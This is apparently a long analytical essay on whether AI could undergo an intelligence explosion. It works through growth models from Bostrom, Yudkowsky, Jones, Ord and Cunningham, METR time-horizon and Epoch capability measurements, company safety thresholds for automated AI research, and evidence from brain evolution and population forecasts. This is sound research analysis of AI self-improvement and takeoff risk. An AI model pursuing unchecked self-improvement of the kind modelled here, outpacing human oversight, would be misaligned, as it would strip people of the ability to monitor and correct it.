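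Any prediction depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as intelligence rises. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves with every doubling of intelligence, p is 2 and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. If recalcitrance doubles instead, growth is linear. In Bostrom's illustrative model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

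In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes those figures from Bostrom and objects that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers has shown that growth of the required kind would continue. Chalmers's main support for the proportionality thesis is his suggestion that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The example also treats intelligence and skill at design as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much less able to design a computer.

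Bostrom suggests, for example, that if engineers first reached human-level AI by simulating a brain, they could then simplify the simulation so that it ran faster. He adds that they could also improve an AI by training it on far more text. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but sees no reason to think that they would improve a system by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom concedes that improvements to simulated brains might soon meet diminishing returns.

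Thorstad adds general reasons for doubt. Research tends to get harder as it proceeds because the easiest discoveries are made first. A single slow component can hold back a whole process, and physical limits eventually constrain improvement. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks. Thorstad concludes that defenders of an intelligence explosion need strong arguments and have not produced them, but not that an explosion is impossible.

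Part of this demand goes beyond what the theory requires. A takeoff that ran through 49 generations and then stopped would satisfy Chalmers, even though the proportionality thesis would then have failed. The evidence from chess is also ambiguous. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

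Diminishing returns do not settle the matter either. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an explosion already include them in their models. Such models can still reach infinity in finite time if machines do the research and better algorithms let more of them run. "Ideas get harder to find" is as incomplete as "gains are proportionate" until someone says how fast the difficulty rises compared with the supply of researchers. But Thorstad is right that Turing's work, a single favourable example from the 1930s and 1940s, is almost no evidence about the hundredth improvement to a modern AI system.

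### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2013

Eleven years before Thorstad's paper, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a way to make both sides commit to precise claims in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He named the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much more cognitive work a mind, or a group of minds, gets back when it uses its work to obtain larger brains, faster brains or better designs for brains.

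Yudkowsky sketched three positions. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns rise only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work produce 6.908 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding those to the original 1,000 raises the improvement only to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly better than break-even, as in the world economy, and AI gradually moves growth to a higher exponential rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted economic doubling times of a month to a year. In the "intelligence explosion", returns are far above break-even and arrive quickly.

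The last two words matter, and Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain why. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the total doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same factor of 1.0006, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is slowed by a similar delay, but one that can rewrite its own software doesn't have to wait.

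The proposal has three steps. First, each side writes its view as curves that relate investment to output, precisely enough that anyone can calculate the consequences. Each side also says which curves it thinks history has refuted, and cites the observations. Second, someone assembles the curves into a single table that shows which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The third step, which is much harder, is to weigh the surviving curves by their simplicity and their fit with history, and to calculate how probable each outcome is.

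Yudkowsky wanted to eliminate curves, because the record is too thin to find the single one that best fits, say, the evolution of the human brain. He expected only a few yes-or-no answers at the end. He thought one would be that an AI does take off explosively, because he believed that history refutes most of the regular curves on which it would not.

This answers Hanson better than anything Yudkowsky said in 2008. An opponent can now ask Yudkowsky which curve he considers refuted, and by which observation. But the 2013 report poses the exercise as an open problem, and its own case for an explosion is informal. Later researchers mostly used a curve from economics.

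### From Jones's model to the growth exponent

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols, as Ord explains them, mean the following:

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher. (It has no connection with the gap that Chalmers calls δ.)
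- λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. It is at most 1, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is above 0, and a higher value means that the difficulty rises faster.

With a fixed number of researchers, this equation rules out an explosion. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β, which falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. Jones attributed steady growth in technology to a growing population, which keeps adding researchers.

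Now let AI systems do the research. If C is the computing power that runs them, the amount of research labour is

L = CA

because twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Put this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and what remains is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with

p = 1 + λ − β

Better algorithms now have two opposite effects. They speed up research by a factor of A^λ, because there are more researchers, and they make each further percentage gain harder by a factor of A^β. This is Bostrom's ratio applied to percentage gains, with the exponents filled in. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Since β is positive, we can divide by it, and the condition becomes

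r = λ/β > 1

where r is the return to research. To see what r means, go back to human researchers and let their number grow at a steady rate. Jones's equation then makes A^β rise, in the long run, in proportion to L^λ, so A rises in proportion to L^(λ/β). One doubling of research effort therefore brings r doublings of efficiency. (Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so it makes no difference which one we count.)

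This gives a test that needs no separate estimates of λ and β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to an intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms alone, with no more chips or human researchers. It compares growth in the efficiency of AI software with growth in research effort. If efficiency has doubled more often than effort, r is above 1. An AI workforce that doubled its own efficiency, and so its own size, would then get its next doubling sooner than the last.

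The substitution L = CA adds the assumptions that AI systems do all the research and that an AI researcher is as good as a human one. It also treats two kinds of efficiency as one. Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to the computing power needed to train a system, but the size of the workforce depends on the computing power needed to run it. Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates.

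The idea of feeding machine labour back into such an equation is older than its use with Jones's model. Ord credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who did this in 1985, and later the roboticist Hans Moravec. Solomonoff started from the regular doubling of computer speed. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems then take over the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

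In Jones's terms, Solomonoff's model has λ = 1 and β = 0, which gives p = 2. Setting λ = 1 is reasonable, since a researcher who thinks twice as fast does not duplicate anyone's work. But β = 0 is unreasonable because it requires that chips never get harder to improve, and Ord notes that sustaining the real trend has taken ever more labour and capital. Chalmers calls Solomonoff's process a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years.

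### How fast is an explosion?

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Then r is 1.2, well above the threshold, and p is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. The pace becomes ten times as fast after about 33 doublings, when efficiency has risen ten-billionfold. If the first doubling takes a year, reaching that pace takes more than thirteen years.

The table compares this case with others.

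| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.11 times as long | never | – |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | equally long | never | – |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.97 times as long | 66 | 10^20 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 33 | 10^10 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | 11 | about 2,000 |

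The third and fourth rows have the same r, but one needs twice as many doublings as the other. This is because p exceeds 1 by λ − β, which depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as their ratio. An estimate of r can therefore show which side of the threshold we are on, but not how strongly growth accelerates. If algorithms reach their limit before a ten-billionfold gain, the tenfold speed-up in the fourth row never happens.

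Progress could still speed up suddenly if research labour jumped. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, we will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If research labour rose a hundredfold overnight and λ were 0.6, progress would at once become about sixteen times as fast, whatever the value of r. In the first row of the table, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If efficiency in that case had been doubling once a year under human researchers, the first doubling after the switch would take about 23 days. Later doublings would slowly lengthen, but about 27 would pass, over eight and a half years, before the pace returned to one a year. Efficiency would by then have risen a hundred-millionfold. People would probably call this an explosion, although the growth rate would fall from the first day of full automation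 onwards.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues replace Jones's single loop with a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the effect rises when the cause rises by 1%. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. With human labour and computing power held fixed, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the paths from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves add up to more than 1.

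In the worked case, existing algorithms affect the speed of progress in two ways. They directly affect how easily researchers find new algorithms, with a strength of 1 − β = 0.5. They also increase the number of AI researchers with an elasticity of 1, and more researchers raise the speed of progress with an elasticity of 0.6. Together, these effects give p = 0.5 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.1.

The diagram is more useful where L = CA is too simple. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1. They are the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency. Jones's model with L = CA amounts to setting the product of the last two at 1, which leaves r > 1. But suppose that research also needs people or experiments that AI can't supply, so that a 1% gain in efficiency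 adds only 0.5% to effective research effort. Then r has to exceed 2. (The 15% threshold that the same authors calculated for 2026 comes from this condition.)

The elasticities can also change over time. Suppose training an AI system has two necessary stages of equal cost, and AI researchers can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts it by half. The loop may be strong at first, but it weakens as the unimproved stage comes to make up most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against an explosion, observing that if a tenth of an algorithm resists improvement, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Neither account establishes how large the resistant part of AI research is, or whether AI systems would eventually learn to improve it.

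If computing power can also grow, there are more paths to include, because more capable AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Several quantities then accumulate at once, so a single total no longer works, and the condition becomes that the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities exceeds 1. This eigenvalue replaces p, and equals it when only algorithmic efficiency accumulates. Strong enough economic loops could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone would fade, but that would not be a software intelligence explosion, and it would go no faster than people could build factories and power stations.

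### The theory in four claims

With computing power and human labour held fixed, the theory now comes down to four claims, each of which needs its own quantity:

1. AI systems can do enough of AI research that better algorithms add to research effort. The quantity is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
2. Ideas get harder to find slowly enough for the loop to gain on itself. The quantity is the return to research, r. Multiplied by the quantity in the first claim, it must exceed 1.
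3. This continues for long enough to matter. The quantity is the number of times efficiency can double before the product falls to 1 or algorithms reach a ceiling.
4. It happens fast. The quantities are the length of the first doubling after AI takes over the research and the amount by which p exceeds 1. The generation time, which is the time needed to go once round the loop, sets a limit on how short the steps can become.

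The first two claims together imply self-sustaining acceleration. The third adds that the acceleration is large, and the fourth that it is sudden. Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true.

None of these claims requires Good's ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that Good assumed far more than the conclusion needs. He guessed that the critical level is well above that of a program that only optimises code, and well below that of a fast machine equivalent of John von Neumann working on many lines of computer science at once. A machine at the critical level might be excellent at designing AI and still poor at persuading people.

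The four claims leave out much of what Yudkowsky argued in 2008. The largest omission is intelligence because, as Ord objects, these models describe only growth in efficiency. Companies can turn some of that efficiency into capability by training larger systems on the same chips. But Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at tasks where no program can reliably grade the answers. In Chalmers's terms, the equation describes G but not its link to H. The omission can also make the models underestimate AI progress. Forethought thinks that new capabilities may have contributed more to that progress than efficiency has, although they are much harder to measure. For example, the work that turned the language model GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made it far more useful in conversation, but no one knows how many doublings of efficiency would equal that improvement.

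Yudkowsky also expected self-modification to change the curve, whereas in Jones's equation λ and β are the same whoever does the research. A better mind might see a shortcut that a million ordinary researchers would miss, and β would then fall as A rose. Historical data on human researchers can't show whether this would happen.

The equation also doesn't support Yudkowsky's expectation that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, with hardly anything in between. If p is 0.85 or 1.1, each doubling time is longer or shorter, respectively, than the last by about a tenth or less, and the process can run for a decade at speeds that people could follow. To rule out values of p in that range, he would have needed estimates of λ and β for AI research, which nobody had in 2008.

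## Can measurements show in advance whether growth will explode?

We can use an estimate of p to predict how growth will behave only if the growth equation has the right form and p stays constant. Ord drops both assumptions and lets the speed of progress be any function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). In this more general model, some results that follow from kA^p no longer hold.

### Faster than every exponential

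With kA^p, growth that outruns every exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date, because both things happen as soon as p exceeds 1. For other functions they can come apart. Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rises above every fixed level. It is singular if the whole climb to infinity takes a finite time. Each small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the condition for singular growth is that this integral is finite:

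time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth can be super-exponential without being singular, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. Ord's example is dA/dt = kA log A. Dividing both sides by A shows that log A grows exponentially. If log A doubles every year and A starts at 2, then A is squared each year, reaching 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first four years. After ten years it has 309 digits.

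The table compares this case with p = 1.5, where growth is singular.

| Doubling | Time it takes if dA/dt = kA^1.5 | Time it takes if dA/dt = kA log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 7.0 months |
| 3rd | 6.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 3.9 months |
| 5th | 3.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 10th | 16 days | 50 days |
| 20th | 12 hours | 26 days |
| All of them | 3.4 years | forever |

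Doubling times get shorter in both columns, but with A log A they shrink too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. The first hundred doublings take 6.7 years, the first thousand take ten, and the total time grows without limit as doublings continue.

Ord thinks A log A could arise if A and log A have different causes. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for the same reason, and also because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But A^1.001 is enough for singular growth, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would make growth slower than exponential. If improvement were continuous, Ord would consider the A log A case of little importance.

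### Loops that run in steps

Improvement is not continuous, however. A differential equation assumes that every gain, however small, starts to speed up research at once, whereas someone has to design and train a new AI system before it can work on the next one. Ord therefore models growth as a series of rounds. Round n takes a generation time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to capability. Growth is then singular if and only if both of these hold:

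- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never grow by more than that total. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

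Growth must meet both conditions to be singular, however easily it meets one of them. Suppose that A starts at 2, each round multiplies it by 2^A, and round n takes 1/n years. A has more than 600 digits within two years, but its growth is not singular because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. Now suppose that round n adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years. This growth is singular, but A takes about a century to reach infinity and is only about 70 after fifty years. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens in the long run, so a singular process can be far slower than a non-singular one for decades.

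Solomonoff's model of ever-faster computers, in which doubling times start at two years and keep halving, meets both conditions. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the first five proceed as before and end after 46.5 months, and every later one takes a full month. When speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers in this version are 64 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed rises about 4,000-fold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

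Ord considers a minimum of this kind very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But scaffolds are a tiny part of what makes AI research productive, so rewriting them repeatedly would soon stop producing gains if the model stayed the same.

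A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, but not super-exponential growth, which continues if each round multiplies capability by more than the last. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case for a strong feedback loop. Measuring doubling times is not enough, because they don't determine generation times. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, and doubling times can fall towards zero while generation times stay fixed. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

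### What a short stretch of growth can show

Whether growth is singular depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only part of that range. Someone who had watched the doubling time fall from a year to about three months over five doublings could not tell which column of the table described their case, given the usual measurement error. They also could not rule out a plateau at the sixth doubling. Slow growth is equally inconclusive, because faster growth may follow.

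Ord concludes that an exponent above 1 over some range is limited evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 is limited evidence against it. It also helps to know whether the exponent has been rising or falling, and how far generation times could still shrink. Rising growth rates alone do not point to a singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A would rise about three-trillion-fold in two years but would never become infinite.

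Near the threshold, a tiny difference in the exponent determines whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, growth with p = 1.001 reaches infinity after 1,443 years, while growth with p = 0.999 never does. The hundredth doubling would take 0.93 years in the first case and 1.07 years in the second. No existing measure of AI progress could distinguish these exponents, and there is no practical need to.

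Observations therefore cannot refute a claim that growth will become infinite, but they can refute a claim about the next few doublings. Suppose someone predicts that, with chips and human labour fixed, each of the next four doublings of algorithmic efficiency will take less time than the one before. A single doubling that takes longer than the one before, by more than the measurement error, would refute the prediction. The four claims that make up the theory do not involve infinity and can be tested in the same way, provided that their defenders say how many doublings they mean.

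AI companies have begun to write such claims into their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes a threshold from Anthropic that applies when AI capabilities improve at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and automated research could plausibly account for much of the difference. The paper also suggests a threshold that several companies could share, which applies when a model makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Either claim could prove false within a year, but only once people agree on how to measure the rate of progress.

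### The choice of scale

Chess shows why that is difficult. The standard Elo scale is logarithmic, so if a program gains 120 points a year, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent double every year. Its progress can correctly be described as either linear or exponential. The odds don't settle how good a player is, either. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the best programs never lose to a human, but we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess.

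We can put any measure of capability A on a logarithmic scale, B = log A, as Elo does for chess. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. If dA/dt = kA log A, A grows super-exponentially but B grows only exponentially. If A is singular, B is singular on the same date, because log A grows without bound whenever A does.

Ord's results about singular growth therefore hold on every scale that goes to infinity when the others do. But whether progress is accelerating, and whether p is above 1, depend on the scale. This is a problem for testing the theory, because we can observe whether growth is accelerating but not whether it is singular.

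One remedy is to choose a scale in advance and justify the choice. Algorithmic efficiency has an advantage as a scale because it is measured by the computing power needed for a task. Computing power is a physical quantity with a true zero, so halving the amount needed means the same thing at every level. However, doubling efficiency doesn't improve what AI systems can do by a fixed amount.

Even the date of a singularity can disappear when progress is measured on a bounded scale instead of an open-ended one. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time between its failures. As its reliability approaches 100%, that time goes to infinity, but on a percentage scale the machine has only reached 100%, where it no longer fails. Ord compares this with the mathematics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and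 physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, one of the two most widely used measures of AI progress, has this property. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

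To find it, METR times professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts every task several times. METR (2026) fits the results with this curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and β determines how steeply the AI's probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a human two hours in minutes.

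An AI system's horizon can grow without limit just because it makes fewer errors. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake for every minute that a task would take a human. It then has a 50% chance of completing a 69-minute task. If the error rate halves, the horizon doubles, and if errors stop, the horizon is infinite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether real systems behave like this. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity, need far more examples than a person to learn something, or be unable to keep learning as it works. Other systems could be much better even at software, solving harder problems with less computing power.

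The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. It also puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Equal increases in the time horizon, whether counted in hours or as multiples, need not be equal gains in ability. In Lewis's example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that single upgrade would have been a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising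 the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The definition of a time horizon also affects its growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but defines an AI's horizon as the length of the longest tasks it completes more reliably than the human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. On this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

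For a fixed definition, the recent doubling time is fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that this changed doubling times by less than 10%. The shape of the curve is less certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that an exponential fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which concentrates on newer models, found that four curves fit about equally well, including an exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve and one that levels off. The analysis also tried a curve with a singularity, and the data barely changed the range of dates the analyst had initially assumed for the singularity, as Ord's argument leads us to expect.

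### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI produces the other leading measure, which combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores through this formula:

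score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models scored on different benchmarks can be compared if other models were scored on both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

The formula contains only differences between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes nothing. Multiplying them all by a constant also changes nothing if the slopes are divided by the same constant. The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper, but *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the public index sets it at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Because the zero is arbitrary, calling one model 10% more capable than another is meaningless on this scale. Lewis argues that even equal steps on the index are equal only by assumption, because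 the formula requires every benchmark to follow the same S-shaped curve.

Ho and colleagues found that the index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so when the index rises at a steady rate, the horizon grows roughly exponentially. Lewis describes the two measures as essentially the same graph with a different vertical axis.

A threshold such as "twice the usual rate of progress" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is specified. On the index, it means that the line becomes twice as steep, so the horizon's doubling time halves. But if we measured progress in hours of horizon gained per month, ordinary exponential growth would double that rate with every doubling of the horizon, and progress would cross the threshold every few months without any change in the trend.

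Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could reveal a doubling of the pace. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. So even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

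On real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. METR's horizons also seemed to speed up that year, but Lewis suspects that this is not independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around then, and they separate similar models more sharply than the older ones did, so steady progress would look faster on them. METR's suite similarly switches from very short tasks to longer ones at about the point where the trend steepens. Lewis considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from proven.

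Even if the acceleration was real, it is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress whether or not AI systems helped to invent it. To show that the feedback loop is responsible, researchers need data on who did the research and with how much computing power, most of which only the companies have. Anthropic gave METR access to such data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

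## What do evolution and economic history show?

Records of AI progress cover only a few years, whereas human brains evolved over millions of years and economies have grown for thousands. But nobody took measurements for most of that time, and brains and economies grew for reasons that may not apply to AI research.

### The evolution of the human brain

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument from human evolution relies on steady or accelerating gains under roughly constant selection. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, he estimates that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years.

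Researchers have measured only the volume and age of skulls, and the rest is inference. Yudkowsky added to that inference in 2013. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If further thinking brought little further advantage, natural selection would keep the saving and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. This is good evidence that the returns on thinking did not collapse as brains grew. It doesn't establish how large those returns were, because most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans probably lies in the brain's design rather than its size.

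In 2013, Yudkowsky used population genetics to answer the worry that intensifying selection had hidden diminishing returns. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s probability of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06% and the time is 87,500 generations, or about two million years. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen that far, human brains would hardly have evolved.

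However, this formula concerns fitness, not intelligence. A tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring if, say, everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. Yudkowsky accepted that this kind of sexual selection would weaken the argument, since an AI working on a scientific problem doesn't get a similarly large benefit from being slightly better.

He also argued that if returns had diminished, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none has poison good enough to drive out the rest. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's different explanation of the gap, which is that human and primate brains differ only modestly and humans won mainly by sharing culture. Sharing plausibly has a threshold. Once a species passes on more than it forgets, knowledge accumulates,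 and a small difference in brains can lead to a huge difference in results. A species crosses such a threshold only once, so we shouldn't expect the same gain again from an AI that already learns from human writing.

Yudkowsky suggested that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold, because we pass on skills slowly through words, while AIs could copy them whole. He also gave the counter-argument that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit. Nobody has a measurement that would show which is right.

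Another objection is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will typically have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one was ten times as hard as another. Likewise, if evolution had to pass several very improbable steps, they should be spread roughly evenly over the Earth's history. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took only a few million years, which is too short for one of these steps. This argument applies only to that last change, and an earlier step may have been very hard.

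Even if Yudkowsky is right about the fossils, they can bear only on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is β in Jones's equation, because natural selection isn't carried out by the brains it produces. Steady improvement from constant effort means that β is 1. If AI systems then do the research, and their labour rises in proportion to A, the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β equals λ, which is at most 1. The hominid record would therefore support an explosion only if growth was faster than linear because improvement was getting easier. This treats brain size as a rough scale for A, and another scale would give another β. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that intensifying selection could explain the apparent acceleration, so the underlying returns might have been "strictly linear". On Yudkowsky's reading, the fossils count against an intelligence fizzle, in which returns are only logarithmic,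 but they don't favour an explosion over ordinary exponential growth.

The rise of human intelligence is also only one case, as Yudkowsky said in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. The essay describes it as a run of lucky discoveries, each leading to the next, in a process "very different from human thought".

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Population growth provides a much clearer test, because somebody wrote down an equation and a date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted this formula to estimates of world population:

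N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

Here τ is the number of years left until late 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The formula solves the growth equation with p just above 2, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster's group argued that people are different because they communicate, which lets a larger population cooperate more effectively against nature.

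The formula fitted 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The group calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that the group was joking.

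For about three decades the forecast did well.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.1 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby keeps a list of the follow-ups, including a 1987 item from *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date.

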